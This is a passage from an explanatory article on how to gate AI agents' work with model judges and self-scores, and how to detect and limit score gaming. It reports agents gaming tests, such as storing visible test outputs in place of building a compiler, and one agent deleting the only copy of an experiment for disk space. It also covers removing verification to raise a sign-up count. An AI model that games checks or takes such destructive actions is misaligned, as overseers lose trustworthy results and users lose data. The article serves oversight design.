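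With the same method, accuracy varied by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points across the five models tested. On the hardest cases, one model tended to reject successful attempts and another to accept failed ones. Changing the model can therefore be worthwhile once the judge has the necessary evidence.

### When the environment catches the error

An agent can succeed without noticing its own mistakes if something else reveals them. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 records of agents doing software engineering, terminal-based tasks and scientific analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent had noticed it.

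When software agents made a mistake, they overlooked it in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of those tasks. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%. Within each field, agents that noticed a mistake were about as likely to solve the task as those that did not.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. In software engineering, a failing test exposes an error and a passing test confirms the repair, even if the agent's reasoning missed the problem. The terminal tasks gave less such feedback. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the feedback while keeping the task the same, and Rahman and colleagues describe the comparison between fields as only indicative.

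They also had six current models read complete records and decide whether each run had gone wrong. The table shows what would happen if three of these models acted as gates for 600 software runs, 49% of which were sound. The figures are calculated from the study's reported precision and recall.

| Judge | False acceptance rate | Sound runs rejected | Precision of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
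| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 48% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 17% | 54% |

GPT-5.5 let through the fewest faulty runs but rejected more than half of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did little better than a gate that accepted everything. On the terminal tasks, the best judge had an F1 score of 88% for finding faulty runs. A judge that called every run faulty would have scored 86%, because three quarters of those runs were faulty.

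Lack of access can't fully explain these errors, because the records included the environment's responses. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the annotated runs and had it choose the best of several attempts at each task. Scout's choices succeeded on 90.2% of one set of terminal tasks, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices from the same attempts. Advani's simple classifiers also outperformed much larger judges. A strong general model can therefore be given useful evidence and still fail to use it.

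### Outside evidence can also mislead

In the sign-up experiment, the agent once removed the step that checked a new user's email address. The simulator measured seven more sign-ups, but the stronger judge rejected the change because it would increase the number of unverified accounts. Park and Choi counted this as one of three improvements the judge wrongly rejected, though many website owners would also have rejected it.

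The simulator counted sign-ups but did not measure whether they were genuine. The count was outside evidence that the agent could not falsify, but it was still a proxy. Under the third gate, an agent that removed every safeguard against fake accounts would pass as long as the count rose. Park and Choi also warn that, over a long run, an agent that sees the sign-up numbers could work out which features the simulator rewards and design the page around them.

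Software tests have the same weakness. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent needed disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The task still counted as solved. The number of solved runs that included irreversible destructive actions was 3 or 14, depending on which of two models classified the actions.

### A test for any gate

Before choosing a judge, an owner can ask one question: could the judge, from what it sees, know that the work is good?

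Two otherwise identical reports may both say that sales rose by 12%, when the claim is true in one case and false in the other. A judge that sees only the text has no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other, however strong it is. If 70% of the reports that look like this are right, then on average 70% of those it accepts will be right. A better model or a stricter prompt can't raise that figure, but checking the claim against the database can.

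*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence a judge can lack. One is the state of an outside system, such as a database or a file. The other is knowledge that is in neither the supplied text nor the judge's training. A judge without that knowledge may reject a valid approach simply because it is unfamiliar, so missing evidence can make a gate too strict as well as too lenient.

A gate can pass this test and still fail in practice, as the agent's own claim did in the second sign-up task and the model judges did on the software records.

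The answer may also depend on the requirement. A judge that reads only the report can check whether the sections are present and the totals add up, but not whether the figures match the database, so its approval is no evidence that they do.

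## How can one tell that a passing score no longer reflects quality?

An owner can look for gaming in the pattern of the scores, compare the scores with checks the model can't see, follow outcomes over time, or have people review a sample of the work.

| Test | What it needs | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores piling up at the threshold | All first-attempt scores, including failing ones | Scores adjusted to reach the pass mark | Models favour certain numbers, and general leniency leaves no pile |
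| Hidden criteria | Checks that the model never sees | Work fitted to the visible criteria | The hidden checks may simply be harder |
| Scores against outcomes | An outcome that the gate doesn't influence | Scores that rise while results stay flat | Outcomes also change for other reasons |
| Random audit | A reliable reviewer and a random sample | The share of accepted work that is faulty | Reviewers make mistakes, and small samples miss small changes |

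### Scores piling up at the threshold

If a grader adjusts scores to reach a pass mark, there will be too many scores just above it and too few just below. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, turned this idea into a formal test, known as the density test. The analyst counts the scores in narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold, and fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side separately. The test then compares the heights of the two curves at the threshold:

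jump = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below).

If the curves meet, the jump is 0. If the curve is twice as high just above the threshold as just below, the jump is ln 2, or about 0.69. McCrary found no significant jump at 50% in vote shares for the US House of Representatives, where no candidate can control the result exactly. McCrary did find strong evidence of a jump in votes on bills inside the House, where members can make deals beforehand.

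In the report pipeline, a bonus for acceptance would produce this pattern, as the earlier derivation showed. But the test is designed for scores that vary almost continuously, so it suits self-scores poorly. A gate at 8 on a whole-number scale has only a few values on each side, and the self-scores that Alves and Vermeersch collected took just eight values. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) warns that conventional tests can perform poorly on such scores and proposes one designed for them. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a review of these methods, also describes a simpler test that compares the number of scores in a narrow window on each side of the threshold. On a 10-point scale, however, there is no particular reason to expect as many 7s as 8s.

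Models also give certain scores more often than others when nothing depends on the score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score 2,284 of its own answers on various scales, with no gate. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave 78.9% of them a 5.0. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% a 7.0. With a gate at 7.0 on the second scale, more than half of the scores would fall exactly on the threshold without any gaming.

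Older models also favoured round scores. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scoring summaries from 1 to 100, gave 90 and 95 far more often than 92. In *CBEval* (2024), a model grading 1,000 student essays favoured multiples of 5. Owners also tend to choose round thresholds, so scores will often peak at the threshold without any gaming.

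Scores can pile up at the threshold because work must reach it to be accepted, or because the model tends to give certain numbers. To tell which, the owner needs to know how the scores would look without the threshold. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measured which numbers models tend to give by asking them for random ones. These numbers differed between models and changed when the prompt included a description of the task, so a baseline from one task may not suit another. The owner could instead move the threshold. If it goes from 90 to 88 and scores then pile up at 88, a tendency to give round numbers is an unlikely explanation.

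A revision loop that stops as soon as a report passes will also leave many final scores just above 8, even if every revision was a real improvement. Testing only first-attempt scores avoids this problem but misses any gaming that happens during revision.

Finding no jump is only weak evidence against manipulation. Fitzgerald (2024) reanalysed data from 36 economics publications and ran 45 such tests, more than 44% of which could not rule out a 50% jump at the threshold. A test can also miss manipulation that runs in both directions. McCrary's example is a teacher who raises some failing scores and lowers an equal number of passing ones, which leaves the counts on each side unchanged.

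### The New York Regents examinations

The best-documented case of this kind comes from schools in New York State, where for many years teachers graded their own pupils' Regents examinations. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied about 1.6 million of these exams in core subjects, taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and the main pass marks were 55 and 65. Under state rules, maths and science papers that scored from 60 to 64 had to be graded twice, which drew teachers' attention to pupils who had just missed 65.

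To estimate how many scores teachers had inflated, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score. They left out the scores that teachers easily could have changed, from five points below a pass mark to the mark itself or a few points above. The curve showed roughly how many exams there would have been at each of those scores without manipulation.

Suppose the curve predicts 500 exams scoring from 60 to 64 and 100 scoring 65, but the actual counts are 300 and 290. Then 200 exams are missing below the pass mark of 65, and 190 extra exams are at it. Dee and colleagues averaged the two figures, which here gives 195 inflated exams, or about a third of the 600 expected from 60 to 65.

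In the real data, they estimated that teachers had inflated 44% of the exams in these ranges and about 6% of all core exams. They also corrected for spikes that inflation did not cause. On one biology exam, for example, two raw marks converted to 77, so that score was about twice as common as 76 or 78. Software that averages and rounds several category scores could create similar spikes in a pipeline.

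Honest correction of grading errors could not easily explain the pattern. It would have lowered some scores as well as raised others, but the distribution was smooth just below the range where teachers re-graded. Exams for younger pupils, which the state graded centrally, showed no jump at their pass marks.

The strongest evidence came from changes in who graded the exams and how. In May 2011, after newspapers reported the pattern, the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring papers that had narrowly failed. In June 2012, about half of the city's high schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools graded the exams at central sites. By June 2013, all the city's high schools used central grading. The table gives the estimated share of exams near the pass mark of 65 that graders inflated.

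| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 pilot | Other schools | Grading rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% | Local grading, re-scoring allowed |
| 2011 | 17.2% | 13.0% | Local grading, no re-scoring |
| 2012 | 0.4% (not significant) | 12.3% | Central grading in pilot schools only |
| 2013 | None detected | None detected | Central grading everywhere |

Ending re-scoring removed most of the manipulation, and central grading removed the rest. Dee and colleagues can't say whether central grading alone would have been enough, because no school had central grading while re-scoring was still allowed.

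A pipeline owner could run a similar trial by having a separate judge that doesn't know the threshold score a random half of the reports, while the model keeps scoring the other half. If the cluster of scores at 8 disappears only in the separate judge's half, self-scoring is the likely cause, unless the two judges favour different numbers.

The method detects only the extra manipulation around the pass mark. If teachers had been equally generous to everyone, the whole distribution would have shifted and no jump would have appeared. Nor would a jump appear if a model overlooked faults in all its reports, or if training had made it more lenient at every level. Most of the failures in the earlier experiments were of this kind, so a bunching test would probably have missed them.

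A cluster of scores just above the cutoff also doesn't show why the grader moved them. In a trial that paid some schools for better results, the paid schools inflated no more of their near-cutoff exams than the unpaid schools (41% against 44%). Dee and colleagues think that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing.

### Criteria that the model can't see

Hidden criteria can expose work that fits the visible checks too closely. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 30 programming tasks, ranging in size from a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

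Agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that a program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test would require all three in one query. The hidden tests added no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference solution passed both sets. The measure is

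gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden test scores varied widely and grew with the size of the program. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Size predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), and some small tasks were also difficult.

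In one extreme case, an agent was asked to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

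Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. There was no sign that the agent had tried to cheat. A gate that relied on the visible tests would have accepted both programs.

A gap can also mean that the hidden tests are harder. Zhao and colleagues checked this by giving agents visible tests that, like the hidden ones, combined features. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work but had lacked the right signal. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The size of the gap shows how far the visible score overstates quality, but not how much of that comes from optimising against the score. An owner could estimate this better by comparing the gap for first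 drafts with the gap for drafts that the pipeline has revised or selected for their scores.

For written reports, the owner could let the model score completeness and clarity, and separately run a hidden check of whether the figures match the database. The hidden check must test something the visible instructions already require, or an honest report could fail it. It also loses its value if the owner starts tuning prompts to pass it.

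A small gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't prove that the work is sound. Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that Anthropic's Claude had built under human supervision, using a large standard set of valid programs as its tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the hidden failures came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which the standard set didn't include. Only the hidden tests revealed this fault, and they may have omissions too.

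### Scores that rise while outcomes stay flat

Gaming often becomes easier to detect over time. If self-scores rise month after month while customers' corrections, sales or test results stay the same, the scores have probably stopped tracking quality. The web service that Park and Choi studied had this pattern.

An appendix to SpecBench includes an earlier study by the same researchers that measured how such a divergence develops. Agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. They could see how fast each kernel ran by itself, but not whether it sped up the training of a complete model. The share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

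Results were mixed when the agent looked for the problem itself. When it reviewed its own history after each apparent improvement, the share of kernel tasks where only the visible score improved fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of problems, that share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% after the same kind of review.

The outcome used to check a passing score must not itself depend on passing. In New York, an inflated exam score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, because pupils had to pass the exam to graduate. It also lowered the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because some pupils moved on without learning the basics. Someone who looked only at graduation rates would have missed this harm. The number of reports delivered is also a poor outcome to use, because it depends on how many reports pass.

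Outcomes can also stay flat because the tasks have become harder or because customers respond slowly. Rescoring a fixed set of old reports whenever the prompt or model changes can reduce this ambiguity. If their average score rises, the judge has become more lenient, because the reports are the same. Scoring recent reports without their revision history, as in the essay experiment, tests whether the conversation is inflating the scores.

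### Why some rejected work needs checking too

If an owner saves effort by reviewing only accepted reports, the reports' scores will usually correlate weakly with the reviewers' ratings even without gaming, because the gate has removed all the low scores. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

In the earlier example of regression to the mean, where quality and scoring error vary equally, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all reports. Among reports that score 8 or more, it is 0.37, even though they are scored the same way.

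Small (2017) made a similar point about graduate admissions in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*. Critics had noted that some successful scientists had low entrance-test scores. Small's simulations showed that correlations among admitted students depend as much on how the university chose them as on any relationship in the wider pool of applicants.

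If the owner can review only accepted work, the slope of quality against score is a better measure than the correlation. In the example, each extra point of score predicts half a point more quality, both among all reports and among accepted ones. But accepted reports have a narrow range of scores, so estimating the slope accurately takes many reviews.

Checking a random sample of rejected reports solves the problem more directly and also lets reviewers estimate the false acceptance rate. In the first example of a gate, the accepted drafts were enough to calculate precision, but calculating the false acceptance rate also required knowing that 30 of the 36 rejected drafts were faulty. If reviewers check every accepted report but only one in 20 rejected reports, each rejected report they check should count 20 times in the totals.

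### How many reports to check

If a share p of accepted reports is faulty, the number of reports needed to estimate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

Estimating a 10% share with a margin of 5 percentage points requires a sample of 138. Smaller margins and detecting a change both require much larger samples.

| What the owner wants to know | Accepted reports to check |
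|---|---|
| A share of about 10%, to within 5 points | 138 |
| The same share, to within 2 points | About 860 |
| The same share, to within 1 point | About 3,460 |
| Whether the share has risen from 10% to 15%, with an 80% chance of detecting it | About 680 before and 680 after |

An audit of 138 reports a month can therefore show that roughly 10% of the work is faulty, but it would often miss a rise to 15%. If reviewers find no faults in 138 reports, the true share could still be about 2%. The sample must also be random, because a reviewer who picks suspicious-looking reports will find more faults but can't use them to estimate the overall share.

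A larger sample doesn't correct a reviewer's mistakes. If reviewers miss a quarter of the faulty reports, a true share of 10% will look like 7.5% however many they read. When the reviewer is another model, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) recommends measuring its error rates on a small set of reliably labelled examples and allowing for them in the analysis. The simplest correction is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

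If the reviewing model flags 12% of reports, and is known to flag 75% of faulty ones and 5% of good ones, the estimated share of faulty reports is (12 − 5) / (75 − 5), or 10%. The labelled examples used to measure those rates should come from work that the gate recently accepted, because a model that detects 75% of ordinary faults may detect far fewer of those that have already passed a similar judge.

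### When no outside measure of quality exists

Some work has no test, database or early outcome to compare with its score. A report recommending a ten-year business strategy, for example, may be impossible to verify for years. Experts can rate it, but the rice study showed that even experts can reward reasoning that no data supports.

In such cases, sound advice and advice that only reads well could earn the same scores, so no test based on scores alone, including the density test, could tell them apart.

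The owner can still test for particular weaknesses. Planting cases that no honest run could pass can reveal access to stored answers. The owner can also deliberately damage some reports, for example by reversing a conclusion or removing a key section, and check whether their scores fall. If the damaged reports still pass, the gate is unreliable. If they fail, the judge detects those kinds of damage but may still miss a bad strategy.

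## Which design choices reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

To reduce gaming, an owner can change how many attempts a report gets, what the self-score decides, the penalty for a false score, which criteria the model knows, who does the scoring and where the threshold sits. The owner can also make acceptance depend on outside evidence and reward honest scoring. Each of these measures rejects some good work, adds expense or causes delay.

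### Limit and count the attempts

Suppose the owner will tolerate a 5% chance of delivering faulty work on a task the model can't do. If the pipeline allows ten attempts, the gate's false acceptance rate has to be about 0.5% per attempt. Dividing by ten keeps the total risk within 5% even if the attempts resemble each other, because the chance that at least one faulty attempt passes never exceeds the sum of the separate chances.

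A stricter gate also rejects more good work. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold of the earlier gate, which accepts 90% of good reports and 10% of faulty ones, to meet the 5% limit, if both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The fourth column covers tasks on which each attempt has an 80% chance of being good. The last column gives the number of faulty reports the gate must reject in a row before the owner can be 95% confident in its rate of accepting faulty reports.

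| Attempts allowed | False acceptance rate needed | Good reports accepted per attempt | Good work delivered on tasks the model can do | Faulty reports needed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 82% | 66% | 59 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 67% | 90% | 179 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 49% | 99% | 598 |

Ten attempts at the strict threshold deliver the most good work here, but only because the calculation treats scoring errors as independent. A judge that marks down something the model does in every report, such as its layout, will keep rejecting good ones. If the same scoring errors recur on every attempt, ten attempts at the strict threshold deliver good work on only about 49% of these tasks, which is worse than a single attempt at the lenient threshold. The strict threshold also uses nearly all ten attempts on every task the model can't do. A self-score that takes only eight values may have no threshold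 with a false acceptance rate near 0.5%.

Any scoring that could lead to acceptance counts as an attempt, whether it scores a revision, rescores the same report or uses a reworded prompt. The amount of feedback also matters. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a study of language models that search for better programs, measures leakage through feedback in bits. It takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of different replies the scorer could give in each round and sums these over all rounds.

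If a loop stops at the first pass and the gate returns only "rejected", the feedback doesn't distinguish one failure from another. Over ten attempts, the model can see only ten different feedback histories, from zero to nine earlier rejections. If the gate also returns the failing score, from 1 to 7, there are about 47 million possible histories, and the model could respond to each with a different report. Written comments reveal far more. Withholding them deprives the model of useful corrections, so a reasonable compromise is to allow full comments while the model is drafting and return only a verdict at the gate.

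A limit on attempts protects against lucky passes but not against leaked answers. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) planted the next day's market returns in a trading strategy. On new data, the strategy had an implausibly high Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 51.5. A statistic that corrects for the number of strategies tried still gave it a perfect score of 1.00.

### Let the self-score direct review

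An owner can use the self-score to choose which reports people check, and base acceptance on something else. In the first example of a gate, 64 drafts passed, 10 of them faulty, and 36 failed, 6 of them good. Reviewing the 36 low-scoring drafts would recover one good draft for every 6 reviews, and reviewing the 64 high-scoring drafts would remove one faulty draft for every 6.4. The rates are nearly equal, so an owner who mainly fears faulty work should review the high-scoring drafts, even though the low-scoring ones look more suspicious.

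In Advani's AppWorld results, admissions of failure were much more reliable than claims of success, so a pipeline could act on admissions immediately and send claims of success to an outside check. As with confessions, this works only as long as the model isn't penalized for admitting failure.

The main drawback is the time reviewers must spend. In the study of regulated firms, people had to review about half of the output even with citations and stated confidence to guide them. An owner could save more time by letting high-scoring reports skip review, but acceptance would then depend on the self-score again.

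### Add random audits

Random audits allow most high-scoring reports to skip review without making a high score completely safe. Let G be the gain from passing with an inflated score, q the probability of an audit, and P the penalty if an audit exposes the inflation. Inflating pays only while

G > qP.

If reviewers audit one report in 20, the penalty for inflating a score must be at least 20 times the gain to deter it. If they catch only three quarters of the inflated scores they audit, the penalty must be about 27 times the gain.

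For a model in training, the penalty is a deduction from its reward. A developer can make the deduction as large as the formula requires, but rare, heavy penalties make training unstable. They also punish only the inflation that auditors detect, so training may shift the model towards faults that auditors miss.

A deployed model usually doesn't learn from one job to the next, so a deduction doesn't change its behaviour. The penalty has to affect something that does adapt. For example, a failed audit can count against the prompt that produced the report, so that an optimiser gains nothing from a lenient prompt. A failed audit can also suspend automatic acceptance and send the whole batch to reviewers. If an outside company runs the pipeline, a failed audit can reduce its payment.

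Auditing 5% of 1,000 reports takes 50 reviews. The audits can't deter unintentional overrating, but they show how often it happens.

### Hide or vary the criteria

A model can't tailor its work to checks it doesn't know about. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this idea as a game between an evaluator who tests AI models and a developer who builds them. Neither knows every task that matters to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by concentrating on those. The paper proves that no fixed set can guarantee the best result for society unless it covers every task that matters.

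In an alternative design, the evaluator tests each model on one task drawn at random from a private set. The developer then does best by improving on every task it thinks might come up. This can encourage work even on tasks the evaluator has never thought of, if the developer knows of them and believes they could be in the test.

One task gives a noisy score. With k tasks, the variance of the average falls to about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across tasks. But every task used also shows the developer something about the evaluator's set. After t rounds, the upper bound on the loss to society is

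4B × kt / (kt + N),

where N is the number of relevant tasks and B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a task. With 400 relevant tasks and ten rounds, the bound is at 9% of its maximum if k is 4 and 29% if k is 16. Using four times as many tasks halves the random error in the score and roughly triples the bound.

Truong and colleagues also simulated the game with tasks based on 48 AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When the task set never changed, the loss grew steadily, and faster if the evaluator used more tasks per round. When the evaluator kept adding tasks to fill gaps, the loss rose and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating them. The simulation used a mathematical formula to represent the developer, so the results show how the trade-off works but not how large it is in practice.

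They discuss testing whole models, whereas random checks can backfire at an acceptance gate. Suppose a gate runs 4 checks, drawn at random from a pool of 40, on each report, and only one of the 40 would detect a certain fault. A report with that fault passes 90% of the time. If each retry brings a new draw, even a report that failed will probably pass the next time with no changes. Random selection therefore suits training and prompt tuning, where it influences what the optimisation favours. At the gate, the owner should run as many of the hidden checks as is practical, or at least use the same selection for every attempt at a task.

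Hidden criteria must also measure the right thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated 13 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) with different shares of their content kept private. Keeping more content private didn't always narrow the gap between a model's published score and how well it served users. The gap widened where the private part gave more credit for skills models were already good at. One benchmark nominally about medical reasoning rewarded general reasoning ability. The study did not test whether any real benchmark has this problem.

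Secrecy makes a gate harder for outsiders to inspect. New checks also take work to develop, and Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

### Combine several judges conservatively

Averaging several judges' scores can hide a serious objection. If five judges give a report 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4, the average is 8 and the report passes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared averaging with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score, here 4. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

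score = average − λ × variance.

They got their best results with λ = 0.5, which gives this report a score of 6. A report that all five judges rate 8 scores 8 under every rule.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" repeats the experiments of Gao and colleagues with five reward models instead of one, and with a quarter of the training comparisons deliberately mislabelled in some runs. It compares averaging the five scores with two more cautious rules, one that takes the lowest score and one that lowers the average when the models disagree. When selecting the best of up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules prevented the decline in quality that usually follows heavy optimisation. Averaging did not prevent it when the labels contained errors. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model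 needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, which noticeably reduced performance.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. Combining reward models helped, especially when they had separate pretraining (the first stage of training) rather than differing only in the final stage. On a summarising task, answers selected using a single reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five reward models that shared their pretraining and 90% for five that did not.

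But some forms of gaming fooled all five reward models. An assistant trained to score well with them learned to put about half of its answers in list form, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for general quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads to outputs unlike the reward models' own training data, and that the reward models all make the same mistake on these outputs, so their agreement looks like certainty.

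A panel's value therefore depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for judges that chose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for judges that decided how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from the other or contradicts it.

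| Panel | Number of judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Older models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

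The three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time; if their votes had been independent, the figure would have been 99.99%. The panel did no better than its best member. Repeated votes by one model help even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among votes from the same Qwen3 model, so nine votes carry barely more information than one.

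Adding weaker judges provides more independent information but can lower accuracy. On general questions, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. On safety questions, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the leading three. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' shared mistakes and choose a voting method.

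A cautious panel requires extra computation and rejects more good work. If five judges each independently reject 10% of good reports, a rule that requires all five to approve rejects 41% of them.

### Set the threshold on labelled data

An owner can set a threshold that has a mathematical guarantee instead of choosing a number such as 8 by intuition. In a simple version of conformal prediction, the owner scores 199 reports that reviewers have identified as faulty, then accepts a new report only if its score is higher than the tenth-highest of those 199 scores.

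If a new faulty report comes from the same process as those 199, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 200. It passes only if it ranks in the top ten, so its chance of passing is at most 10 in 200, or 5%. This limit holds however the scores are distributed and however badly calibrated they are. But the gate can still be useless, because it accepts nothing if ten or more of the faulty reports have the maximum score.

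To limit the average share of faulty reports accepted to 0.5%, the owner would accept only reports that score higher than all 199 known faulty ones. This average is taken over many possible sets of 199 faulty reports, so a particular threshold may do worse. That is why the earlier table required 598 for 95% confidence. If one report in ten is faulty, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 reports to find 199 faulty ones.

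Selective prediction, a related approach, limits the share of errors among the answers a system accepts. Kohli describes one such system, Trust-or-Escalate, which uses a single model's confidence to decide which cases to pass to people. Any guarantee about accepted work depends on the mix of tasks, as precision does.

These guarantees stop holding when someone optimises against the score, because the new reports come from a different process than the labelled ones. Retrying alone is enough to break them, since a 5% false acceptance rate gives a faulty report a 40% chance of being accepted at least once in ten independent attempts. The owner can account for retries by labelling the final output of the whole retry loop and using the highest score from each task, but any change to the prompt, the model or the number of attempts requires new labels.

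Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments show that the old labels can mislead. Their 25 reward models for each task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary examples. But when the researchers selected or trained outputs to score well on one model, the others disagreed with it more and rated those outputs lower. A threshold based on ordinary examples would not have detected this change.

### The best test when a score can be falsified

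*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out how to design an acceptance test when the party taking it can cheat. In its model, an agent always wants approval and can make a case look better than it is, but bigger lies reduce the agent's payoff more. One of its examples is a car maker that programs its vehicles to emit less during official tests.

The best test sets a stricter standard than the decision-maker's own. It also gives some cases below the decision-maker's standard a small chance of approval, just large enough to make cheating pointless. The table applies this result to reports with true quality spread evenly from 1 to 10, where the owner wants to accept only those with a true quality of 7 or more. Passing is worth 1 to the model, and each point it adds by cheating reduces that value by the same amount.

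| Cost of adding one point | Standard the test should set | Chance of approval for a report worth 7 or more | Chance for a report worth 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 60% | 25% |
| 0 | No standard is useful | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, raising a 7 to a 9 costs exactly what passing is worth, so inflating a report worth 7 breaks even and inflating a worse one loses. In the second row, making a 6.5 look like a 10 costs 0.875, which would leave a profit of 0.125. Approving 6.5s 12.5% of the time without inflation removes the reason to cheat. In the last row, the test provides no information, so the owner does best by rejecting everything.

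The design in the first row works only because models inflate the scores of good reports too. A report honestly scored 8 would have just a 50% chance of approval, so the design is a poor fit for a model that has learned to score itself honestly.

A model can write a higher number with no effort, so a self-score with no further safeguards belongs in the last row if the model knows its report's true quality and wants only to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta count expected fines among the costs of cheating, so audits can move the owner up the table. Auditing 5% of reports, with a penalty of 10 for each point of exaggeration, gives an expected cost of 0.5 per point, as in the first row. When cheating has no cost, they find that the test can be informative only if there is a way to detect cheating.

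Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study decisions of degree, such as how much review a report receives. The decision-maker sets

response = β × score + constant,

and a larger β gives the agent more reason to inflate the score. Agents also differ in how readily they inflate, so the decision-maker can't simply subtract a fixed amount. In their worked example, the best β would be 1 if nobody manipulated the score. The table adds the average squared error that their formula gives for each choice.

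| How the decision-maker chooses β | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores manipulation | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps re-estimating until β stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best value | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |

Lowering β slightly below 0.68 wastes a little information but reduces manipulation, and at first the gain is larger than the loss. Once β is 0.59, the scores become more reliable, and a fresh analysis would put the best β at 0.74. The decision-maker has to keep β at 0.59 anyway, or the manipulation will return.

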